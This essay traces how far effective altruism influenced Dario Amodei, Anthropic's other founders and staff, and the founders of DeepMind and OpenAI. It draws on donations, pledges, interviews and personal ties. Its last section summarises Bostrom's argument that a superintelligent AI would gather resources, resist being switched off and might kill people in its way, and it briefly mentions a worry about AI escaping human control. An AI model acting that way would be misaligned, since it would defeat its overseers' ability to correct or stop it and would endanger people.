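In the comments, a reader signing as "Parent" told Amodei that he obviously wasn't a parent. Toby Ord, who had launched Giving What We Can seven months earlier, objected that a child who survives can expect all the years an adult has left, and more. Karnofsky defended Amodei's weights with research in which people valued a 20-year-old's life about four times as highly as a newborn's. The founders of two of the first EA organisations were thus arguing about Amodei's ethics a year and a half before the movement had a name.

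Amodei wrote the post at GiveWell's invitation, for readers who would approve of careful giving, which is the situation Mills warned about. But $10,000 is a lot of money for a graduate student, and he is unlikely to have donated it just to sound good in a blog post. There is little doubt that he compared ways of doing good and acted on his conclusion.

The post does not discuss AI or existential risk. The closest it comes to the distant future is the question of whether saving children affects population growth, which Amodei found too hard to weigh. He liked "highly tangible" benefits and short chains of cause and effect, and work on existential risk usually offers neither.

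### Recruiting other donors

Amodei also got other people involved. Sinick had looked at GiveWell in 2007 on another friend's advice, then forgotten about it. Amodei directed him to it again in 2009, and by 2012 Sinick was on its staff. Sinick thinks he would have found GiveWell eventually, but perhaps too late to work there.

At a wedding in June 2010, Sinick met Jeff Kaufman, the blogger who later listed possible names for the movement, and argued for GiveWell's approach. He also put Kaufman in touch with Amodei, and the two talked over Skype. Kaufman (2013), in *My Effective Altruism Timeline*, recalls that Amodei was trying to assemble an "effective altruism" community, "though the term didn't exist yet". Kaufman found the idea of a community strange and didn't take it up, though he later changed his mind.

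The two testimonies are not fully independent, since Kaufman knew Amodei through Sinick, but Kaufman remembers the Skype call himself. In 2022, when a podcast host connected the siblings' early giving with the EA community, Amodei replied that there was "no such community at that time", according to the Future of Life Institute. That was correct, though by Kaufman's account Amodei had been trying to start one.

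Effective altruists often describe Amodei as the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. The encyclopaedia article *Giving What We Can* lists him as a signatory. The first 18 names on the organisation's own list, *A powerful community of effective givers*, all date from November 2009 and do not include his. The organisation had 64 members after a year, so the 43rd would have signed between late 2009 and late 2010. His exact place matters little, because the VillageReach donation shows he was giving by then.

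### From theoretical physics to the retina

Amodei started his graduate work at Princeton in theoretical physics and then moved to biology. He has explained the move differently over the years. In July 2017 he told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted to understand intelligence by understanding the brain (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). In 2022 he gave the Future of Life Institute two reasons, curiosity about intelligence and the hope of treating mental illness and other disease. In 2025 Big Technology traced the switch to the death of his father, Riccardo.

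Amodei had a reason to talk about his father's death in 2025, because critics were calling him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down. He answered that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He didn't mention the death in a 2017 podcast about machine learning careers, but few people would bring up a parent's death in that setting, so the omission proves little. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, also believes the loss shaped his life, but her account is from 2025 too.

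Within four years of the death of Amodei's father, a breakthrough turned his illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. When Amodei switched to biology, he could know that science might one day cure the disease, but not yet that slightly faster research would have saved his father. That lesson therefore cannot explain the switch, though it could have influenced his move to AI several years later.

Amodei's work in biology fits both explanations. At Princeton he studied the retina because it let him record a whole population of nerve cells at once, and he helped invent a better sensor for doing so. "He wasn't trying to be an ophthalmologist," his contemporary Stephanie Palmer told Big Technology. Curiosity about the brain seems to have motivated this work. At Stanford he then looked for proteins that would reveal spreading cancer, which seems more likely to have been motivated by his father's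 death from an illness.

EA has no part in any of these accounts. 80,000 Hours did not exist until 2011, and a general wish to improve the world would hardly explain choosing to study the retina in particular. EA ideas are very unlikely to have caused this decision.

### From tumours to speech recognition

Amodei's move to AI is harder to judge, partly because one of his reasons sounds so much like EA. His earliest explanation cited here is from an August 2016 podcast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016).

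| Interview | Audience | Why he went into AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conn, 2016 | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk | Deep neural networks were making striking advances in vision, speech and language |
| Wiblin, 2017 | 80,000 Hours | AI had started to work, and building intelligence looked like a better way to understand it than studying the brain |
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | The same nonprofit | Results from 2012 or 2013 convinced him; AI could explain intelligence and was the "biggest lever" on problems in science and health |
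| Big Technology, 2025 | General technology readers | Biology was too complex for human researchers, and AI might do the work of thousands of them |

He told every audience that AI had begun to work. He told none of them that he went into AI to make it safe.

Amodei also mentioned "leverage" in 2017, but when explaining why AI was important, not how he had come to work on it. When Wiblin asked how he had moved from physics to AI, Amodei talked about understanding intelligence. When Wiblin asked for a quick pitch on why AI was so important, he said that human intelligence had produced medicine, flight and everything else, so a machine that matched or exceeded it could help with nearly every problem. Reducing the risks, he said, would have leverage as well. He then compared a career in AI with one in biology, where you can try to cure some disease, and said AI was "more getting to the root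 of problems".

That comparison between careers resembles his choice between the charities VillageReach and Stop TB. He gave this explanation nearly three years after the decision, and it was the kind that listeners to an EA careers podcast would want to hear. But it is more credible because he gave a similar reason in 2025 to readers of Big Technology, most of whom presumably had no interest in EA.

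Even if leverage was a real motive for Amodei, he probably didn't get it from effective altruism. Karnofsky was still sceptical about AI risk for much of this period, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants only in 2015. 80,000 Hours was best known for advising people to earn to give. A corporate job in AI would have suited that advice, but Amodei has said companies attracted him because they had money for research. He considered founding a start-up and leaned towards Google before choosing Baidu, where Andrew Ng had $100 million to spend on AI and was assembling a team.

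A common cause best fits Amodei's decision to move into AI. He had been curious about intelligence for years, he was frustrated with biology, and neural networks had suddenly started to work. His old wish to do as much good as possible may have added to the attraction, but a physicist with the same curiosity and no interest in ethics might well have made the same move.

At Baidu, Amodei saw speech recognition improve predictably as the team added data and computing power. He told Big Technology that these trends had a big impact on him, and they explain why he came to expect very powerful AI. People sometimes use them to explain his career, but they don't explain why he entered the field, because he saw them only after joining Baidu.

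### Safety work and a shared house

In the 2016 podcast, Amodei traced his interest in safety to systems that failed unpredictably. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers was almost as good as a human, but did worse with accents or in noisy rooms. A Google photo system labelled Black people as gorillas. He was also becoming interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting, and thought more could go wrong once such systems controlled cars or robots. He told Conn that he had known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a while and found it thought-provoking, but preferred to study systems that researchers could already build.

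None of that requires EA. But Andrew Ng worked with the same speech recognisers at Baidu and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Greg Diamos, another member of the team, called the scaling trends the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. Seeing brittle systems and smooth trends evidently did not lead everyone at Baidu to become a safety researcher. Two colleagues are a very small comparison group, though, and they differed from Amodei in many ways besides ethics.

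In 2015 Open Philanthropy, an EA grantmaker, asked Amodei, one of its scientific advisors, to help judge safety research. It had contributed $1,186,000 to a Future of Life Institute competition for grants to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Amodei joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff thought the process might also have helped "Dario's engagement with AI safety", though they were less confident about this than about the other benefits.

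Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016 after ten months at Google, so he reached Google in about September 2015. The competition opened in the first half of 2015, so he was probably still at Baidu when he read the first proposals. Big Technology's account dates his interest in safety to his time at Google, which is too late.

Two of the five people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were already on Sinick's 2013 list of impressive people "seriously interested in effective altruism". The paper describes five ways that machine learning systems can go wrong, and it keeps to the language of machine learning. That is weak evidence against EA influence, since Amodei told Wiblin that many researchers associated AI safety with fears of malevolent machines, and that he wanted a research agenda they could act on.

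He also lived with effective altruists. In 2016 he shared a house in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Karnofsky, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which explains a $30 million grant to OpenAI, confirms the arrangement. It discloses that Amodei and Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. This disclosure is still available, but from August 2017 the organisation removed most others like it from its website, partly to protect people's privacy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

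Karnofsky and Amodei could have influenced each other while they lived together. Karnofsky came to take AI risk seriously after getting to know AI researchers, and Amodei was an AI researcher. Open Philanthropy also relied heavily on its technical advisors when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the most promising companies to work with. Amodei, who by then worked at OpenAI, was one of those advisors.

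By July 2017 Amodei's case for safety research looked a lot like a grantmaker's argument from neglectedness. He told Kaufman that companies tend to underinvest in safety because it pays off more in the long run than the short run. Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) also records Amodei's view that the risk would be much higher if human-level AI needed only existing methods and a lot more scaling. The smooth trends at Baidu had given him a reason to think this might be the case.

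He was less pessimistic than some people around EA. He associated the view that catastrophe was the likely or default outcome with Yudkowsky's institute, and told Wiblin that he did not share it. He thought there might be a better than even chance that safety would become straightforward as powerful AI got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth doing even if most of the smoke comes from a barbecue. He also wanted problems that he could test on current systems, because long chains of reasoning tend to lose touch with reality. He had distrusted Stop TB in 2010 for much the same reason.

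EA probably influenced this decision. Open Philanthropy, its largest grantmaker, had him reading safety proposals before he published on the subject, and he lived and wrote with people who thought it important. His experience at Baidu might have led him to safety work anyway, though perhaps later and with different people. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is a poor explanation for his move there, since it came eight months after he joined. He said he went for the talented researchers and because it was a good place to think about safety.

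### Leaving OpenAI

In December 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with his sister and several colleagues to found Anthropic. He had held EA ideas for at least ten years by then, so this was not a case of later adoption. The main alternative to EA influence as an explanation for his departure is a quarrel.

Amodei emphasises principle in his own accounts. In 2022 he told the Future of Life Institute that the founders wanted the whole organisation to be devoted to one bet, on scaling AI up and making it safe. In 2025 he told Big Technology that if a company's leaders are not honest and sincere, its employees are "just contributing to something bad".

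The investigation in To Vima gives a messier account of Amodei's departure from OpenAI. Amodei resented what he saw as a lack of credit for his work, and he fought to keep OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from working on the language models. When Sam Altman, the chief executive, came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman. Those demands are about power and personalities, though someone worried about safety might want power for that reason. Even his principled objections were not always specific to EA. In 2017 he considered quitting over a proposal to sell advanced AI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China, because it seemed to him close to treason.

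The best evidence of his reasons at the time is a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI. In it he distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He wrote this for colleagues during a bitter dispute, and some of them may have read it as a case for leaving with him.

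The quarrel can explain why he left better than it can explain what he did next. If he had only wanted to get away from Brockman, he could have gone back to Google. He wanted a company that put the public good first, which fits the views he had held since at least 2010. His decision to build it around AI safety fits what he had learned at Baidu and from his EA friends since 2015.

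## Anthropic's other founders and senior staff

Dario Amodei gave to charity on GiveWell's advice for years before he worked in AI. The people who built Anthropic with him had different histories with EA. One pledged a tenth of her income as a young philosopher. Another decided to work on AI after reading a book, and called himself an effective altruist about three years later. Several have said very little about EA in public.

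Daniela Amodei counts seven founders, including herself and her brother. Ben Mann, an engineer, also has the title of co-founder, which makes eight. The table leaves out Dario Amodei and adds three senior employees: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, and the philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who went to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. "By" before a year means that the person had published work on AI by then and may have started earlier. An empty cell means there is no dated evidence.

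| Person | Earliest dated tie to EA | Start in AI | Order | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei | 2017, wedding website (small gifts as a student, by her later account) | 2018, OpenAI | EA first | Good on the order, weak on the cause |
| Jack Clark | | 2016, OpenAI | | Weak: he signed a pledge, but the date is missing |
| Ben Mann | 2019, blog post | Chose AI around 2016, at OpenAI by 2020 | AI first, EA label later | Fair: relies on his memory in 2025 |
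| Chris Olah | | By 2014 | | |
| Tom Brown | | By 2017 | | |
| Jared Kaplan | | By 2018 | | |
| Sam McCandlish | | By 2018 | | |
| Amanda Askell | About the end of 2010, pledge | 2018, OpenAI | EA first | Good on the order, weak on the cause |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2007, GiveWell | 2015, first AI grants; 2025, Anthropic | EA first | Strong: dated documents |
| Joe Carlsmith | 2019, Open Philanthropy | 2019, as a researcher; 2025, Anthropic | Both together, then the company | Strong on the move to Anthropic |

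### Askell and Daniela Amodei

Askell took up EA long before she worked in AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists her among the signatories of the Giving What We Can pledge, and effective altruists usually describe her as the organisation's 67th member. It had 64 members in November 2010, so she probably signed soon after. She then wrote a doctoral thesis in philosophy and joined OpenAI in 2018.

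Her thesis was about ethics in a universe with infinitely many people. If a world already contains infinite happiness, adding a million happy lives leaves the total where it was:

$$\infty + 10^{6} = \infty$$

People can then no longer use the rule of doing as much good as possible to decide what to do. Askell studied what follows from a weaker rule, that one world is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The puzzle matters most to people who, like longtermists, want to add up well-being over an enormous future, and it would be an odd subject for someone planning a career at an AI company.

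She wasn't a late adopter of EA. The pledge cost her money, and she couldn't have taken it to get a job at OpenAI, which didn't exist for another five years. It is harder to say whether EA led her to work there. Few philosophers worked at AI companies in 2018, and concern about the long-run effects of AI would explain such an unusual choice, but so would a shortage of academic jobs, or a taste for difficult new questions that had first drawn her to EA.

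Daniela Amodei's career looks much less planned. In an interview at Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), she said she graduated with a literature degree in 2009, during the recession. She started in global health because it seemed wrong to her that being born in America gave her food, water and medicine that other people lacked. She felt that she wasn't having enough impact and needed skills, so she went into politics, working on a campaign and on Capitol Hill. She then left for Stripe, a payments company that then had about 40 employees. Her friends in Washington couldn't understand the move. She stayed at Stripe for almost six years.

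Daniela Amodei was close to EA before she went to OpenAI in 2018. The website for her wedding to Holden Karnofsky in October 2017 described them both as "excited about effective altruism". In 2025 she told a journalist that she did not identify with the term.

It is less clear that EA took her to OpenAI. Singer and GiveWell start from the unfairness of being born in one country and not another, but so do many people in international development. She told the Stanford students that she had followed her interests, her abilities and the chance of a big impact. She also said that a start-up offered more money than a political campaign and an easier life than working 80-hour weeks. People inventing noble motives don't usually add that, so her account is fairly believable. But she was speaking to business students, many of them worried about their lack of a technical background, and the story of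 a curious generalist suited them well.

Daniela Amodei explained her move to OpenAI only by saying that things had "snowballed". She had at least three connections there. Her brother already worked there. Greg Brockman, its co-founder, had been chief technology officer at Stripe while she was there. Karnofsky's organisation had funded OpenAI, and he sat on its board. Any of these connections could have led to the job without any discussion of philosophy. Her wish to do good probably made the job more attractive, but someone with the same contacts and no interest in EA might easily have taken it.

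### Mann and Clark

Ben Mann explained on a podcast in July 2025 why he decided to join OpenAI (transcript in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025). He grew up on science fiction about galaxy-spanning civilisations, so he could easily imagine thinking machines. Around 2016 he read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the difficulty of making a very powerful AI share human values. The danger "became real" for him, and he immediately decided that he had to join OpenAI. He knew about OpenAI, then a tiny laboratory, only because a friend knew Brockman.

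He did not say when he started at OpenAI. He remembered Elon Musk being around, which fits a start before Musk left the board in February 2018, though he may have been describing OpenAI as he first heard of it. By 2020 he was a lead author on the paper about GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI famous among researchers. He also spent a couple of months at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

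Mann published a blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" in 2019, according to Transformer. The word "now" suggests that he hadn't done so before, which would mean he adopted the label about three years after he chose AI. His reasons for adopting it are uncertain. In the podcast, he said that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, convinced him in 2019 that he could see how to get to human-level AI. He also said that he read *Replacing Guilt* that year, a book by Nate Soares of MIRI about working on very serious problems without being crushed by them. Either might have drawn him closer to EA, but their only connection to the blog post is the year.

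Mann's decision to work on AI after reading Bostrom's book is good evidence that arguments about existential risk can change a career, but it is poor evidence that EA, as a movement or a method, changed his. One could count the book as EA influence because Bostrom supplied much of the thinking behind longtermism. But he had been writing about the danger of superintelligent AI since before the movement existed, and a reader who accepts that such AI would be hard to control need not give away a tenth of their income or compare charities.

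Mann's memory could be wrong after nine years, but a book that changes someone's plans is the kind of noticeable cause that Nisbett and Wilson thought people could report correctly. He was also a software engineer who had worked at Google and had a friend with a connection to OpenAI, and many engineers like that moved into AI in those years without reading Bostrom.

By 2025 he reasoned like an EA grantmaker, in terms of importance and neglectedness. He put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI between 0 and 10%. He said the industry was spending about $300 billion a year while perhaps fewer than a thousand people in the world worked on safety, so one more person could make a large difference even if things would probably go well. He recommended 80,000 Hours to listeners who wanted to help. But we can't infer from this how he reasoned in 2016, before he had spent years among people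 who talk this way.

Jack Clark is the hardest of the pledge signers to classify as a case of early influence or later adoption. He covered AI as a reporter at Bloomberg and moved to OpenAI in 2016 to work on communications and policy. Transformer names him as a signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge but gives no date. If he signed before joining OpenAI, he already held EA views as a journalist and may have brought them with him, but if he signed afterward, he could have picked them up from colleagues. He was already writing about neural networks as a reporter, so he did not need EA to find OpenAI interesting, and the pledge does not commit him to anything concerning AI.

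### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky left a hedge fund to start GiveWell in 2007, eight years before Open Philanthropy funded any work on AI, so nobody could suspect him of taking up EA to justify a technology job. His case is also useful because he explained, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (September 2016), how he changed his mind about AI risk. He heard the argument in 2007 and rejected it for years before spending a great deal of a foundation's money on the problem.

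Michael Vassar, Carl Shulman and the others who told Karnofsky about it in 2007 belonged to the circle around the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong later grew. They showed him Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good. Karnofsky enjoyed their company and style of reasoning, and he could see the logic. But no impressive experts endorsed Yudkowsky's institute, and its staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else. Many supporters told him the goal was so important that even a minute chance of success justified a donation. He tried such arguments on friends, who generally found them crazy but hard to refute. He even suspected that his liking for the arguments was a weakness.

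In 2011 Karnofsky began to think harder about it, partly because people kept asking him whether to donate to the institute. He settled on the objection that advanced AI could well be a tool rather than an agent, in which case much of the danger would disappear. An agent pursues a goal by acting in the world, while a tool works out an answer and leaves the person to act on it, as a map application displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. None of the institute's supporters gave him a good reason to expect agents, and friends in technical fields found the idea of a tool natural. He guessed that the silent experts had the same objection in mind, and published it with his other criticisms in 2012.

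His confidence in those experts then fell apart in stages:

- **2013.** He moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the risk, or feared looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it.
- **2014.** In January his team began a short investigation. By June he was writing that the lack of activity was probably a gap, and that he hoped to make AI a priority if so.
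- **Later in 2014.** *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics unpersuasive, and he saw no AI researcher raise his objection about tools.
- **2015.** Reports from a conference on AI risk convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. Over the year he also came to change his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the field.

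The argument was only part of what persuaded him. He thought *Superintelligence* made much the same case he had been hearing from Yudkowsky's institute, though more clearly and carefully, and that case had failed to move him for seven years. What had mainly changed was his evidence about what experts believed. Relying on expert opinion is a sensible way for someone without technical training to judge a technical claim, but it means the book's reception influenced him more than its reasoning. He also learned some relevant computer science. Reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than he had assumed, and deep learning made it look harder to inspect what a system was doing.

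Karnofsky's regard for the EA community and his concern about AI risk also reinforced each other. As his opinion of the community rose, he gave more weight to its arguments, and one of the biggest reasons his opinion rose was that the community seemed to have been right about AI so early. Neither view can simply have caused the other, though he already aimed to do as much good as possible in 2007, before he held either.

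Karnofsky described his change of mind nine years later, but unlike most such accounts, his can be checked against his notes from 2011, his criticisms from 2012 and his remarks from June 2014. His explanation of *why* he changed is less reliable. He was telling the public why the foundation he directed now funded work he had once doubted, so he had good reason to describe the change as a careful response to evidence.

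Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, which Fortune (2025) reported after he updated his LinkedIn profile. By then he had treated AI as a priority for nearly ten years. His marriage to Anthropic's president might help explain why he chose that company, but it does little to explain why he works on AI, since he was already leaning towards AI in 2014 and his reasons for doubt were gone by early 2015.

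### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith (2025) explained his career move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published on 3 November. He had left Open Philanthropy at the end of October and expected to start at Anthropic in mid-November, so working there could not have influenced his account.

He had joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and later led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The team wanted to study AI the way GiveWell studies mosquito nets, and to publish its reasoning so that a sceptical outsider could check it. EA paid him to think about AI for almost seven years. But EA may not have been the source of his interest, since he remembers hoping, before he took the job, for a chance to work out what he thought about AI.

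He moved because he thought Anthropic might be the best place for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He would help write Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. He then went through the case against joining in much more detail than people usually give when they announce a new job.

One objection is that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, so improving it does little good. Carlsmith gave this some weight, but replied that an obedient system could also cause a catastrophe, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he asked for, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may be unclear.

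A more basic objection is that Anthropic does harm by speeding up a race between companies. He thought the company did more good than harm, because an AI developer can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how it tests for danger. The industry also seemed worse to him without Anthropic. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think his decision depended on it, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also conceded that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the talent in AI safety, and that he was about to make this worse.

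This is GiveWell's question about what happens with and without a donation, applied to one man's job. Given what he had done since 2019, EA very probably shaped the decision. The post is weaker evidence because both employers saw it before he published it, though he said he spoke only for himself. He also chose not to explain how Anthropic compared with his other options, which a reader would need to know to judge whether he followed his own method. He wrote that he planned to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably even if his Anthropic shares lost their value, but admitted that some risk of bias remained.

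### The other four founders

Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish all did AI research before Anthropic existed. Olah was writing about neural networks in 2014 and later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei. Brown worked with Amodei and Paul Christiano on a 2017 paper about training AI systems from human judgments, and later led the GPT-3 paper. Kaplan, a physics professor at Johns Hopkins, and McCandlish, also a physicist, published a paper with Amodei in 2018 on how to train neural networks efficiently.

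It is unclear whether four of Anthropic's founders, Olah, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish, are effective altruists. All seven founders in Daniela Amodei's count, including these four, have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but a rich person can make such a promise without being an effective altruist. Olah and Brown had worked on safety with people committed to EA, which is equally consistent with EA influence and with a machine learning researcher's interest in the problems. The smooth improvement of AI systems with scale would be enough to explain Kaplan's and McCandlish's careers, just as Dario Amodei's results at Baidu explain why he expected powerful AI.

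### Friends, managers and spouses

A sceptic could conclude that arguments had little to do with these people's views. They were friends, housemates, colleagues and couples, and people tend to take on the views of those they like. In Lofland and Stark's model of religious conversion, close bonds with members are an important factor.

Anthropic's founders were close. In the Stanford interview, Daniela Amodei said that she had known Kaplan and Olah for about 15 years, or since around 2011. Brown and McCandlish had been roommates, and Kaplan and McCandlish had worked together at Stanford. According to McDowell, Amodei and her brother had between them managed all the other founders at OpenAI. People in that position might follow a boss they trust into a new company without sharing all of the boss's ethical beliefs.

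OpenAI's culture may have pushed Anthropic's future founders closer together. Mann remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talking about three "tribes", for safety, research and the start-up, which had to keep one another in check. Mann thought this was the wrong way to run a company whose mission was to make AI safe. Safety researchers would also have learned from this division who their allies were. Mann describes the people who left as basically the leaders of the safety teams.

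But friendship doesn't generally explain who came to hold which views. Karnofsky spent about four years around the people who worried about AI, and he liked them. He went to their conference in 2011, but published a long criticism of their main institute the following year. He changed his mind only when AI researchers, most of whom he had never met, did not react to Bostrom's book as he had expected. Kaplan and Olah have been friends with the Amodeis for longer than four years, and there is no dated sign that either took up EA. This is weak evidence that they didn't, because they rarely discuss the subject in public.

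Karnofsky considered the question in 2016 and thought his changing social circle had played a part, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and introduced him to other people's views. He told Open Philanthropy's readers that his other housemates were more like himself, sympathetic to the goals of effective altruists but "not tightly integrated" into the community. He lived with both Amodeis at some point that year, so he may have had them in mind. If so, this is a rare description of their relationship to effective altruism, written years before anyone at Anthropic had a reason to play the connection up or down. There is some reason to doubt that the influence on Karnofsky was minor, however, because the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment also denied an influence that didn't sound like a good reason.

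Marriages are even harder to interpret, since people often choose partners who already agree with them. Daniela Amodei cared about global health before she married a co-founder of GiveWell. Askell signed a pledge that her future husband, William MacAskill, had helped create, but she was also a philosopher strongly interested in his subject. In both cases, shared views could have led to the relationship, the relationship could have strengthened the views, or both. It also makes little sense to ask whether a view spread through marriage or through arguments when both spouses are philosophers who probably discussed those arguments with each other.

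It is similarly hard to tell whether Anthropic's employees in general were effective altruists before they joined. Transformer reported that nearly 30 of them registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Working at Anthropic may have turned some of them into effective altruists, or the company may have hired people who already were. Three of the registrants were recruiters, and a company that recruits at EA conferences will employ effective altruists even if working there changes nobody's mind. Anthropic had more than a thousand employees by the middle of 2025, so fewer than 3% of them registered, though others may hold the same views and not attend. Karnofsky has described many of the company's employees as "socially integrated" into the AI safety community, but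 they may have formed those friendships before or after joining Anthropic.

Personal ties clearly helped people find jobs. Mann got his goal from a book, but he learned where to pursue it through a friend of a friend. Before Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI, her brother, her husband and a former colleague already had connections to it. Such ties can influence where people work without changing what they believe, so they could explain why so many people with similar views ended up at one company, even if each had formed those views alone.

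Carlsmith recorded his views when he joined Anthropic, which makes it easier to tell whether working there changes them. He wrote that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the opinions around them, and that an AI company might be an echo chamber. He also wrote that he was substantially more worried than the typical person at Anthropic that AI systems would escape human control, and that he might push harder for regulation. He refused to promise that he would never come to agree with his colleagues, because they might be right. If he does, readers can look for the evidence that changed his mind.

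## Founders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's leaders often had EA ties, but they also had other reasons to work on AI, so it is hard to tell how much the ties mattered. The founders of the other frontier companies are a useful comparison because few of them had any commitment to EA. If they built similar companies, founding one doesn't require a commitment to EA, although EA could still affect what kind of company a founder builds.

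The table lists the earliest dated sign that each founder worried about AI and their earliest dated contact with people in or close to EA. An empty cell means there is no dated evidence from before the company's founding.

| Founder | Concern about AI | Contact with EA | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2008, doctoral thesis | | DeepMind, 2010 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2014, ethics board at Google | | DeepMind, 2010 |
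| Elon Musk | June 2014, television interview | August 2015, conference panel | OpenAI, 2015; xAI, 2023 |
| Sam Altman | February 2015, blog post | By March 2015, readers of his drafts | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Ilya Sutskever | December 2015, launch announcement | July 2015, dinner with Dario Amodei | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | December 2015, launch announcement | July 2015, the same dinner | OpenAI, 2015 |

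### DeepMind and its first investors

Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was writing about superhuman machines three years before EA had a name. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), measured an agent's intelligence by how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

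Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, and $V$ is the agent's expected reward there. An agent scores highly if it is good at getting whatever the environment rewards, whether or not that is good for people. Legg saw the danger in this and wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, gave him a prize for his work.

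In Jonathan Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg listed the safety of advanced AI among his current interests. He didn't mention DeepMind among his projects, so he probably gave the interview before 2010. In June 2011 he answered questions for *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, which a LessWrong contributor ran, and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. That December he repeated his forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. Legg had co-founded DeepMind to build the technology he considered the century's greatest risk, before there was an EA movement that could have persuaded him to do so.

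Hassabis has often said that he has wanted to build thinking machines since his teens, and his career is consistent with that recollection. He was a chess prodigy, helped create the computer game *Theme Park* at 17, and completed a doctorate in neuroscience on memory and imagination in 2009. The dated evidence of his concern about AI's dangers is later than the evidence of Legg's. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders got Google to agree to an ethics board for AI. A LessWrong contributor then asked Legg whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011, but Legg replied that the company was not talking to the media.

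DeepMind's first funding also came from outside effective altruism. Its first major backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had funded the Singularity Institute and helped start its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Hassabis and Legg met him in August 2010, when they both spoke at the summit.

Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, told Edge that he had helped build the internet telephone service Skype and sold his shares in 2005. In May 2011 he discussed the Singularity Institute by phone with Karnofsky, who still doubted that it deserved donations. According to their edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn thought the institute's most important contribution by far was to point out the problem of making AI friendly. He said it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that the AI developers he had spoken to weren't necessarily aware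 of it. Tallinn was therefore worried about AI before he became one of EA's most prominent backers and invested in Anthropic.

Tallinn said in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power* that OpenAI "was largely developed around the safety effort", whereas DeepMind "tacked this capability on later". He thought the safety staff at both were very competent. Legg's thesis shows what he believed in 2008, but he could have held that belief for years before DeepMind hired anyone to act on it.

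### Bostrom's book and the founding of OpenAI

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, however pointless. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Such a machine could kill people simply because they were in its way.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew far more on transhumanism and Yudkowsky than on Singer. A founder could be alarmed by the book, as Ben Mann was, without adopting the rest of EA. The book did have some connection to the movement, since by 2014 Bostrom's institute shared offices in Oxford with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

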